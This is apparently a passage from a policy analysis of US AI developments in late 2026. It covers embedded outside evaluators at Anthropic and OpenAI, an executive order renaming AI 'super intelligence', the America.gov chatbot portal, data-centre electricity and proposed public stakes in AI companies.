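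OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed range of subjects and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

| | Who evaluates | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| The accord | An independent auditor or evaluator | Nothing is guaranteed |
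| Anthropic | Six METR employees with staff-like access | METR's reports, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI | Four organisations, each with an agreed scope | Their reports, with redactions and possible delays |

Executives could not quietly skip an audit if METR's employees were already working inside the company and METR could tell the public that it had lost access. Both arrangements are still voluntary, however. Anthropic or OpenAI could end them, and a company with something to hide would have the strongest reason to do so. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could also matter a great deal if a report criticised a model that was about to go on sale.

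In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published in November, Amodei proposed making much of this compulsory. He wants a law requiring frontier companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. Under his proposal, the government could block training it considered too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

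The waiting period goes furthest beyond the accord because it deals with the speed of development. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months and all work on its successor stopped during the wait, each cycle would take eight or nine months, and progress would slow by a quarter to a third. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working. But the wait would give evaluators two or three months to study a model before it began to influence the design of the next.

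David Sacks, who had praised the accord in September, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. His criticism has some force against compulsory assessments and testing, because Anthropic can afford a large compliance department more easily than a new competitor can. It is less convincing against the waiting period, which would hold back the leading company most, and Anthropic was leading when Amodei proposed it. Congress could also exempt small companies, as California did when it reserved its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

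No published account of these three steps links them to the accord, although the documents may mention it in passing. Anthropic's arrangement looks more like Amodei keeping the promise in his September essay to let evaluators in. The accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to follow, since Brockman had signed a promise to use outside evaluators, but Altman had also endorsed Amodei's call two weeks before the lunch.

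## The order renaming artificial intelligence

Unlike the accord, the order Trump signed later that day is binding, but it mostly governs the wording federal agencies use. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the official text of Executive Order 14434, went online at 5:17 pm, so Trump probably signed it within an hour and a half of the press briefing. Musk had already corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at that briefing.

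### What agencies have to write

The order mainly instructs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms. The same sentence of the order, reproduced in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of 'Artificial Intelligence' and 'AI' in any applicable setting".

Taken literally, this is absurd, because an official who received a letter asking how the agency used AI would have to pretend not to understand it. Officials are much more likely to answer the question and write "SI" in the reply, and the phrase "applicable setting" is vague enough to allow that.

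The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes which documents have to change:

| Must use the new term | May keep the old term |
|---|---|
| Official correspondence | Statutes |
| Public communications | Existing regulations |
| Websites | Existing contracts and grants |
| Reports | Earlier presidential actions |
| Policy documents and other non-statutory materials | Technical and other documents already issued |

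Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), therefore keeps its title. An official who writes about it now has to use "Artificial Intelligence" when giving the title and "SI" when referring to the technology elsewhere.

Agencies must comply only "to the maximum extent permitted by law". A president cannot change a statute by executive order, so any name fixed by Congress stays. Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, for example, and that remains its legal name even if the office uses another. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes the phrase "permitted by law" as an admission that the order may not reach very far. That is a little harsh, because the phrase is routine in executive orders and no statute dictates the wording of most agency publications.

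Inside the Suits points out that the order sets no deadline for agencies to adopt the new name. An agency whose website still says "AI" has therefore not broken any rule, although the White House may contact the agency's head about it.

### Why a spam filter is super intelligence

Trump's order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), so the two terms cover the same things. That definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Trump's January 2025 order on AI, reproduced by the customs-law website CustomsMobile, also used it to define "artificial intelligence".

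They cover a lot. An ordinary spam filter meets each part of the statute's main test:

| Part of the definition | The spam filter |
|---|---|
| A machine-based system | A program on a mail server |
| Objectives set by people | Keep junk out of the inbox |
| Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Estimates the chance that a message is junk and decides where to put it |
| Influences real or virtual environments | Changes what appears in the inbox |

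Under the statute, such systems also take in information about their surroundings, automatically build a model from it and use the model to work out what to do. A filter that learns from old messages fits this description, but one with a single handwritten rule, such as "block every message that contains the word *lottery*", probably doesn't, because it builds no model.

The model can be extremely simple. Suppose a filter has seen 1,000 junk messages, of which 40 contained the word "lottery", and 1,000 genuine ones, of which one did. If junk and genuine mail are equally common, the chance that a new message with that word is junk is

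*40 / (40 + 1) = 97.6%*

Real filters combine many words in this way, and newer ones use more elaborate methods. But the federal government's term for a program that did only this simple arithmetic would still be "super intelligence".

The definition was just as broad when its subject was called AI, but that caused less trouble because "artificial" describes how something came about and so fits systems of any ability. "Super" implies exceptional ability, which a spam filter covered by the same definition doesn't have.

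Researchers were already using the one-word form for AI far beyond human ability, a meaning the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the administration's sense, government departments have used superintelligence to sort email for many years. The same claim would be major news in the older sense, because it would mean that the departments had AI far more capable than people.

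A space distinguishes the government's new term from "superintelligence", but even people who write about the order leave it out. Giella (2026) spells the new term as one word in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and so does the summary of *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), an analysis by a data privacy and AI lawyer.

The confusion matters most when people argue about what the government should restrict. On 23 September, the day after Trump announced the new name at the United Nations, members of Congress presented a bill that would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. If Congress passed it and also wrote the administration's term into law, American law would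 contain two terms that sound identical, one for a banned technology and the other for software on every government computer.

Opponents of regulation run into the same problem. Kratsios's rejection of global controls at the Security Council that week sounds different depending on which meaning the listener has in mind. Hardly anyone wants an international treaty on spam filters, but a treaty on machines that could outthink everyone alive is a serious proposal. Giella notes that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. That warning might confuse a reader who had learned the word from a federal website as a name for software that already helps people renew their passports.

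### Where the name came from

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would "officially" change the name of AI because the existing one made the technology seem "fake". Lee (2026), in *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*, reports that the State Department acted the same day, a week before the order. Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed the bureau that runs American missions to the UN and told staff to use the new term throughout their documents and positions. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explained the phrase's original meaning on the evening of Trump's speech, so the clash with the technical term was obvious from the start.

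Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Super intelligence won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

The poll shows very little about what the public wanted. Nobody could vote to keep "artificial intelligence", and the voters were people who follow Trump and cared enough to take part. More votes would not have fixed either problem. Trump had also already told the General Assembly which name he would use.

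His complaint about the word "artificial" is a better argument than the poll. The word can mean "made by people", as in artificial light, or "not real", as in artificial flowers. Someone who hears "artificial intelligence" in the second sense might conclude that the machine only appears to think, and underestimate it.

The White House gave a slightly different reason in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to Stanciuc, the White House objected that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

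The name's history gives this some support. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, used the name in a 1955 proposal for a summer research workshop. He and his three co-authors conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. "Simulate" is fairly close to "copy". But the field outgrew that description long ago, and the name did not prevent that. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does more than copy them, and people still call it AI.

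McCarthy's choice was partly promotional too. He later said he wanted to distinguish his subject from cybernetics, an established field that studied feedback and control in machines and animals. Both men chose a name to change how people saw the technology. But McCarthy was naming something researchers hoped to build, and his name made no claim about how intelligent it would be, while Trump applied a much grander name to everything they had already built.

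The president was still defending the new name on 4 December. In remarks that Giella quotes, he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care, but insisted that the name was "a much more accurate term". The call for care is a concession from a president who had called the existential threat from AI a hoax in September. It makes sense only if he was thinking of the most powerful models, since AI such as a spam filter doesn't require that kind of caution.

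### The definition Kratsios had to write

The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, until 28 November, 60 days, to propose legislation defining super intelligence in federal law. He had to consider whether the new definition should replace the one in the statute, and to recommend any further steps for introducing it across the executive branch.

It is unclear whether he met the deadline. No news report of a proposal seems to have appeared by 6 December, when Giella said the term's meaning was still causing confusion. This is only weak evidence that he missed it, because the order required him to send his proposal to the president, who could keep it private indefinitely.

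The simplest proposal is for Congress to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the statute and keep the scope the same, so a spam filter would legally count as super intelligence. This would be harmless but tedious, since Wiley lists several other laws that might need matching changes, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the authorisations for AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

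A more useful proposal would keep "artificial intelligence" for the broad category and reserve "super intelligence" for the most capable systems. Congress could then impose duties such as outside testing on those systems without burdening every company that uses an email filter. The definition would need a workable threshold, perhaps based on computing power, as in California's law, or on what a model can do in tests. But this would contradict the order's usage, and agencies would have to change many of their documents back. It would also make the most capable systems easier to regulate, which Trump may not want.

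Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech to the Security Council. That is a reasonable guess about the proposal's tone, but the speech covered policy on innovation, testing and law enforcement, and offers little guidance on what a definition should include or exclude.

The old definition stays in force until Congress changes it. Congress has little reason to hurry, because agencies can use the new name without its help.

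### How agencies took it up

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, last updated its web page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after Trump signed the order. The page describes NIST's "super intelligence efforts", but its links still lead to the "AI Risk Management Framework", a guide that many companies use to manage the dangers of their AI systems. Wiley quotes NIST as saying it "is working to update its communications to incorporate the term".

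The mixture is legitimate because the framework is an existing document. It is probably also wise, since companies refer to the framework by name in their policies and contracts, and a new title would make them check whether the contents had changed too.

At NASA, the pressure came from the administrator, Jared Isaacman, who had been on the guest list for the lunch. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal documents and meeting recordings to show how the agency was rushing to change its communications and digital systems. Senior officials pushed for faster changes, and some employees were concerned.

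In October, a State Department cable extended the term from one bureau to the whole department. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the cable covered emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not legal language or historical records. New bodies, such as the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October, used the term in their names from the start. Giella reports that the White House also launched a competition for children to explore super intelligence.

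The White House was slower to update its own website. When it posted the fact sheet, the menu on the same page still included "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.gov. Inside the Suits found "Lead the World in AI" still there three days later. Some agencies were still using "AI" in December, according to Giella, although Trump has said that anyone who doesn't use the new term is "the enemy".

This uneven adoption is unsurprising. An outsider would struggle to enforce an order like this in court, so compliance depends on how much each agency head wants to please the president. Isaacman had good reason to want to, since Trump had once withdrawn his nomination. A less anxious agency head could reasonably decide that the agency's programmers had more important work.

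### The trouble for companies

The order does not require anyone outside the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence". Companies still have to deal with federal documents that use it, and Wiley expects it to spread to guidance and to solicitations, which invite companies to bid for contracts. The firm warns that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. Dickey also sees the terminology as a challenge for the people who run those programmes, even though the legal definitions have not changed.

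Suppose an agency asks every bidder to list the SI systems it uses. A small engineering firm has a spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants. Its manager would answer correctly if asked about "AI", but takes SI to mean machines cleverer than people and answers "none". That answer is false under the order's definition, and a false statement in a federal bid can be expensive.

This is easily remedied. The agency can print the definition next to the question, and a company can add a line to its policies saying that "SI" in a federal document means AI as defined in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). That line would become outdated if Congress adopted a different definition, so lawyers have some reason to wait for Kratsios's proposal before making longer revisions.

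The new name could cause some difficulty in contracts that run for several years. One signed in 2025 might limit the contractor's use of "AI", while an amendment in 2027 imposes new duties for "SI". A court would probably treat the two terms as the same, given the order's definition, but one side could still spend money arguing that they were meant to differ.

Researchers and journalists who search federal records for "artificial intelligence" will find fewer documents from after September 2026, and could wrongly conclude that agencies had lost interest in the technology.

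The order also creates a risk for consumers. A company could advertise its spam filter as "super intelligence" and point out that the federal government uses the same term. Regulators can still act against a misleading advertisement, but they would find it awkward to argue that the phrase misleads people when their own websites use it the same way.

### Rebranding or ambition

There is a strong case for seeing the order as a rebranding, because it changed the name of a technology but not its legal definition. Trump and the White House justified the change by how the old name sounded. Stanciuc places the order in a series of Trump's renamings, after those of a gulf and a lake.

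The order's title supports a more generous reading, that Trump was declaring what he expected AI to become. The phrase "era of super intelligence" fairly describes what the companies at the lunch were trying to build, and several of their leaders thought they were close. A name can also influence people's priorities. A young scientist might find super intelligence a more exciting subject than artificial intelligence, and an official might take it more seriously in a budget meeting.

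This second reading would be more convincing if the order had committed the government to something difficult. President Kennedy's promise to land a man on the Moon had a deadline and a large budget, and anyone could see whether NASA had kept it. The only deadline in Trump's order was for a definition. Its directives, as Wiley describes them, set no goal for what the technology should be able to do and did nothing to bring Musk's age of abundance closer.

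The name could still affect the argument over safety, though the direction is hard to predict. People who use "super intelligence" every day to fill in government forms may stop taking warnings about superintelligence seriously. Or they may take the name literally and ask why the government lets companies build it under only voluntary rules. Most voters in the Quinnipiac poll were already concerned about a threat to human survival, so the second reaction is plausible. There is no good evidence that Trump intended either reaction.

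## America.gov, data centres and the search for an AI chief

Trump signed three executive orders on 29 September. One renamed AI, one dealt with ticks and mosquitoes, and one told agencies to bring their main public services onto America.gov, the website he had unveiled that morning. He also promoted data centres that day and said he was "very close" to naming an AI "czar", but signed no order on either subject.

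### America.gov

The site opens with a chat box where visitors can type or speak a question, such as how to replace a Social Security card, and attach a document. The AI takes its answer from the federal government's roughly 29,000 websites and links to the pages it used. When Axios asked how to invest in a child's future, the AI said it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, and then described what families typically do. Scribner reports that the site runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, though it doesn't prominently name either.

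Trump called America.gov "a reinvention of your government for the 21st century". In early November it still mainly directed people to other federal websites, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026). The promise is that people will be able to complete whole tasks on the site itself.

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | The site answers questions | Done |
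| December 2026 | The first online passport applications | Promised by an official |
| 28 December 2026 | The White House budget office tells agencies how to comply | Required by the order |
| Early 2027 | Forms, applications and renewals in one place | Promised on the site |
| End of 2027 | Most Americans can apply for a passport online | Promised by an official |

The official is Mary Bati, chief information officer of the National Design Studio, which built the site. Trump created the studio in August 2025 to make federal services easier to use and better looking, according to the White House.

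The legal instrument is Executive Order 14432. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a section-by-section blog post on the order, explains that it covers services with more than 100,000 users a year. The order excludes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service. The tax exception is large because filing taxes is the one piece of federal paperwork that most adults face every year.

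Sources disagree about the deadline. *特朗普推出AI政府门户America.gov，签署行政令要求各机构90天内整合接入*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that every agency must connect its public systems within 90 days. The blog Bureaucracy Times reports that the 90 days apply to the budget office's instructions. The blog is more likely to be right, because it cites the order's sections and the Chinese article places the deadline in 2025, before Trump signed the order. It would also be odd to demand full integration by December 2026 while promising most Americans an online passport application a year later.

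Users will sign in through Login.gov, an existing federal service that checks who they are. In *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026), budget director Russell Vought had already told agencies in August to adopt it. He complained that people needed several accounts to deal with the government and that agencies paid repeatedly to verify the same person.

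Bati said her studio would not be "adjudicating passports", because the State Department would still decide each application. America.gov can therefore make an application easier to find and submit, but the applicant may wait just as long for a decision.

The same limit applies to benefits. *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 2026) describes a proposal by former officials to change the underlying systems that determine eligibility and enrol people. This is the harder problem, because someone who loses a job may need health cover, food assistance and unemployment pay from programmes that define income differently. A chatbot that links to all three still leaves that person with three forms to fill in. But a portal is much quicker to build than a new eligibility system, and it can help people who don't know that a benefit exists.

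### Accuracy and privacy

At launch, the site's answers contradicted some of Trump's claims and gave Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 election. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reported the same pattern. This was a good sign, because it meant the AI was following its sources even when they embarrassed the president. Scribner adds that the site later stopped answering some political questions, which suggests someone had changed its instructions.

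According to the site, third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers. But the administration is not a third party, and it controls the websites that the answers come from. If an agency publishes something false, the chatbot will probably repeat it, with a link that makes it look well supported.

Ordinary mistakes are likely to affect more people. If the site answered a million questions and got 99% right, it would still give 10,000 wrong answers, perhaps about a deadline or a fee. At present a careful user can click the link and check. Mistakes will matter more once the site can submit forms, because they could then end up in someone's application. Outside technologists told FedScoop that the real test was whether the service could securely make government easier to use, and that the chatbot did not yet do that.

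The privacy question also changes once people sign in. America.gov does not currently require an account, and Joe Gebbia, the chief design officer, said at the launch that the site does not track its users. According to 鲍, the site's privacy notice says that the AI providers keep neither questions nor answers, although America.gov may store answers for up to two hours.

The order describes a site that people sign in to. It rules out a central system of records about Americans, but Bureaucracy Times points out that a single login would still open records at many agencies, and that the order does not address what logs the login leaves behind. Those logs could reveal a good deal about a person even if they contained no medical or financial records. For example, they could show that someone signed in to Veterans Affairs at midnight and then looked up disability payments.

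A single well-protected login may be safer than five accounts with the same weak password, but a thief who steals it gets access to more. The administration could answer much of this concern by publishing what Login.gov records, how long it keeps the records and who may search them.

Musk's company, xAI, supplies one of the two models, and at the launch Trump credited Musk with the original idea of using technology to transform the government. 鲍 reports that the purchasing process and contracts behind the AI are not transparent. None of this shows that xAI got favourable terms, but publishing the contracts would let outsiders check.

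### More data centres

Trump discussed the demands that data centres place on local communities, according to Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Responding to opposition, he told reporters that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities" and that the only reason to oppose data centres was to "end up being backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

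There was no visible mechanism for carrying out the promise, and press accounts of the day contain no figure from any company. The hundreds of billions of dollars that executives announced at the 2025 dinner were for their companies' own investment, so they don't show what a host town would receive.

The insult misrepresents the choice a town faces. A data centre employs many people during construction but few afterwards, so the lasting local benefit is mostly tax revenue. Residents weigh that revenue against noise, water use, lost land and the risk of higher electricity bills. They can believe that the country needs more data centres and still prefer that the next one be built somewhere else. Trump's warning that companies will build overseas doesn't change this, because the town would bear very little of the national loss, so a written offer to pay for a school would be more persuasive.

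Trump had taken two formal steps before the lunch, both of which Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub* summarises. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up federal permits and ease environmental reviews for data centres, and to open federal land to them. The order binds agencies, but many of the disputes over data centres are about local planning permission, which it cannot grant.

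The other step, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation of 4 March 2026, deals with household electricity bills. A data centre can raise these bills in two ways. If a utility with two million customers spends $1 billion on power lines for a new site and spreads the cost evenly among them, each customer pays $500. The data centre also buys a great deal of electricity, which raises the price for everybody if supply doesn't grow to match.

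The proclamation encourages AI companies to prevent both by paying for new power stations and grid upgrades, and by negotiating separate rates with state governments and grid operators. This is sensible, because a company that pays for its own lines removes the $500 charge, and one that adds as much power as it uses should leave the price roughly where it was. Timing is a weakness, because a data centre can open years before the power station meant to supply it. Separate rates also need care, because if a company closes its site after five years, households could inherit the remaining cost of the equipment unless the company's contract requires it to keep paying.

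Greenberg Traurig describes the policy as "guaranteeing" that households avoid higher costs, but a proclamation cannot guarantee that. State regulators set most household rates, and the president cannot order them to approve a particular rate. Trump has completed the proclamation, but the protection depends on separate agreements in each state. The best test is whether regulators have approved rates that make the companies pay.

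### Why power limits abundance

Electricity bills may seem a long way from an age of abundance, but Musk's forecast depends on machines doing most of the work, and every machine needs power. A robot needs it for its motors, and also for the computing that decides what the motors should do, some of which would probably happen in a data centre:

*power needed = number of robots × (power for the body + power for the computing)*

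If a robot's body uses 0.5 kilowatts on average and its share of a data centre, including cooling, uses 1.5, a hundred million robots would need 200 gigawatts. That is 40% of the roughly 500 gigawatts that American power stations produce on average. One robot for each of the country's 270 million adults would need 540 gigawatts, more than the country generates now. Mining the metal and building the robots would take additional energy.

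These figures are only illustrative, and better chips would reduce them. If the computing needed half as much power, the robots for 270 million adults would use about 340 gigawatts. The output of an automated economy is the power available multiplied by efficiency, the output per unit of power. If power grows by 3% a year and efficiency by 7%, output grows by about 10%. Most of the growth can therefore come from efficiency, but efficiency has to keep improving every year, and it may improve faster for computing than for physical work such as lifting bricks.

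This is why local opposition matters to Musk's prediction. A county that refuses a data centre delays some of the computing, but less than a state may delay by refusing a power line. Trump has also tried to reduce the cost of equipping data centres. In January 2026 he put a 25% tariff on advanced chips but, according to Greenberg Traurig, made broad exceptions that include equipment for American data centres.

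People who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome the local resistance, since it restrains the companies without federal action. But it is a crude restraint, because a shortage of computing power affects a hospital's diagnostic software as well as the training of a dangerous model, and the richest AI companies can outbid the hospital for what remains.

### The AI chief

Trump said he was "very close" to unveiling an AI czar, according to a Deadline report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). "Czar" is an informal title for a White House official who coordinates policy on one subject across many agencies. A czar usually doesn't need Senate confirmation and has little legal power. By contrast, Congress created the post of national cyber director by statute, and the Senate must confirm the person who fills it.

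An AI czar could still be useful. In June, for example, a czar could have brought together the White House officials behind the voluntary framework and the Commerce Department officials restricting Anthropic's models, and asked the president to choose one approach. But the department would have kept the power to impose export controls, so a czar whom the president ignored could have done nothing about them.

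David Sacks, the investor who attended the lunch, held the post earlier in Trump's second term and was also responsible for cryptocurrency. Trump's January 2025 order on AI put Sacks and two other officials in charge of writing a national AI plan, which the White House published that July, on the same day as the order on data-centre permits. Ben Buchanan had done a similar job under President Biden as special adviser on AI. Sacks evidently kept some influence after giving up the title, since Basu still called him a Trump AI adviser the day after the lunch.

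The closest match to Trump's promise is Jay Clayton's appointment in October to lead the Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear whether Clayton was the czar Trump had in mind or Trump meant a separate post. As director of national intelligence, Clayton has the rank to call agencies together, but he must also run the intelligence agencies, which leaves him less time for electricity rates or planning disputes. That job would draw him towards foreign threats and misuse, whereas Sacks had worked on helping the industry grow.

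TechSpot reports that Trump also spoke of a board to oversee the safety of AI tools but did not say who would serve on it. He may have been describing the company board committees in the accord. A government board would be a much bigger change.

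## What the administration's policy offers on sharing the gains

None of the three orders Trump signed on 29 September dealt with incomes. Basu sums up Trump's terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Anything the administration offered people without wages was in its other policies, mainly a proposed public stake in AI companies and a savings scheme for children.

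### The golden age and the age of abundance

Trump said "This is the golden age of America" in a 2025 speech published by govinfo, the government's document archive, and pointed to the factories being built around the country. In Miami that November, he also cited falling prices and a revival of the American dream, according to Fox Business' *Trump says American dream is 'surging back to life' under his presidency*. The White House credits tax reforms, deregulation and record investment in AI.

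| | Musk's age of abundance | Trump's golden age |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A high income and excellent medical care | Factories, investment, lower prices, national strength |
| For whom | Everyone in the world | Americans |
| Means | AI and robots | Tax cuts, deregulation, private investment |
| When | No date | Already begun |

Trump's and Musk's visions both include cheaper goods and heavy spending on AI, but they differ over work. In Trump's golden age, people share in the gains mostly by getting a job. A factory staffed entirely by robots would fit Musk's vision, but it would do little for the workers Trump has in mind unless they owned part of it.

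Neither Trump nor any of his officials seems to have endorsed or rejected "universal high income", at the press briefing or later. Musk attended a "Golden Age of American Innovation Summit" in Washington on 8 October, according to a photo caption in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* (Brady, 2026), but his attendance does not show that he and the administration agree about incomes. Trump had come closest to endorsing the idea in June, when he said the public "will become very rich" if the government took stakes in AI companies, according to *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (Mitchell, 2026).

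### What officials think of cash payments

David Sacks was the firmest opponent of cash payments. In 2025, while he was AI czar, he dismissed a future in which people stop working and live on government benefits as a left-wing fantasy that would not happen. Musk's universal high income looks a lot like that future if the money comes from the Treasury, as Musk proposed in June 2026.

Vance also dislikes cash payments, but he takes the underlying problem more seriously. He told the podcast host Steven Bartlett that the industrial revolution did not cause mass joblessness but made the rich far richer, which in Europe led to fascism and communism. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that he still opposes redistribution because he thinks it makes the poor subservient to the rich. He prefers what the administration calls "pre-distribution",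 which would give ordinary people "a seat at the bargaining table".

Under pre-distribution, people own assets or have bargaining power before the profits arrive, whereas under redistribution the government taxes the profits afterwards and hands out the money. The distinction is real, because a future Congress can cut a benefit more easily than it can confiscate shares. But it is hard to see why a dividend would make people less subservient than a government cheque of the same size, since both are regular payments for no work. Owning two shares in a company with billions of them also gives a person little say in how it is run.

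The same article claims that Trump likes the idea of a controlling stake in every American AI company, but Vance's quoted words don't support that. According to a later Tom's Hardware report, Vance said the president prefers equity to cash payouts.

The preference for equity has not yet become a plan. In The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, was not surprised by the lack of a plan and said that no country seemed to have thought through how to handle AI's effects on work.

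### The public stake in AI companies

Sam Altman first pitched a government stake in OpenAI in early 2025, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper calling for a "Public Wealth Fund". In the version officials discussed, the companies would donate shares to the government, so taxpayers would pay nothing for them, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The fund would pay citizens directly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

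Trump took up the idea on 5 June, telling reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. He added that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. The Washington Examiner's *Trump to meet with AI companies as White House explores public stake* (2026) has "leases" instead of "pieces", probably a mishearing, since a lease wouldn't make anyone a part-owner.

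He had good reason to want that. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a revolt among Trump's own supporters. Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast was repeatedly attacking the AI companies, and the White House kept rebuffing Republican lawmakers who were worried about job losses and child safety and wanted limits on the industry.

The talks were less advanced than Trump implied. He said he had spoken to all the companies and would meet them the following week, but Tech Times cites a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic was not in talks about equity. Five days later, Mitchell noted reports that the executives had not received invitations.

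The administration was also divided over where the shares should go. Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, according to a Semafor report cited in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026). The choice matters for anyone who loses a job, because a fund can pay adults every year, whereas Trump Accounts are for children.

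The most definite version emerged on 2 July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered 5% of its shares and wanted every leading American developer to do the same. The proposal followed the example of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were still "conceptual", according to The Decoder.

No deal appears to have followed by early December. One obstacle is the apparent lack of a legal mechanism; Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found none. The government took its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting CHIPS Act grants into shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress.

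### What a stake would pay

NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) valued 5% of OpenAI at $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take a 50% stake in every AI company with more than $200 million in yearly sales. His office put the fund's value at $7 trillion and expected a 5% dividend.

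| Public stake | Value | Per American | Yearly dividend at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

Even these dividends are optimistic because, as Munis points out, OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. A company without profits can pay a dividend only by using up its capital or borrowing. When reporters asked Sanders about this, he replied, "We will see what happens." Trump's claim that a stake would make the public very rich is therefore far from true at the valuations of the time.

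It is less wrong if Musk is right about robots, because the value of a stake grows with the profits of the companies. Take the economy of $135 trillion a year that would be needed to pay every adult $100,000 from a fifth of output. Suppose AI and robot companies earned 40% of that output as profit and paid all of it out. The public's yearly income per adult would be

*stake × 40% × $135 trillion / 270 million adults*

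A 50% stake would pay each adult $100,000 and a 5% stake would pay $10,000. The assumptions are generous, since companies normally keep some of their profits to invest, and competition might drive profits well below 40% of output. Industry advocates had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Stakes of that size would give people only a modest basic income, even in the economy Musk predicts.

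Another objection is the conflict of interest. In June the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and Axios observes that a shareholding would give the government a financial interest in the outcome. If each month's delay of a popular model cost OpenAI's shareholders $10 billion, a government with 5% would lose $500 million a month by insisting on more safety tests. That is small relative to the federal budget, but it would matter to the managers of a fund that owned little else. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to gain the administration's favour.

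Sacks warned in June that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a central government AI that monitors people and ties their benefits to approved behaviour. His warning applies more strongly to Sanders's bill, which gives a seven-member public commission half the voting shares, than to a small stake without votes. Sanders wants the commission to have those votes so that it can block decisions that harm the public. Congress could instead give the public a large share of the profits and no say in management, but it would then have to control dangerous models through ordinary regulation, which Trump opposes.

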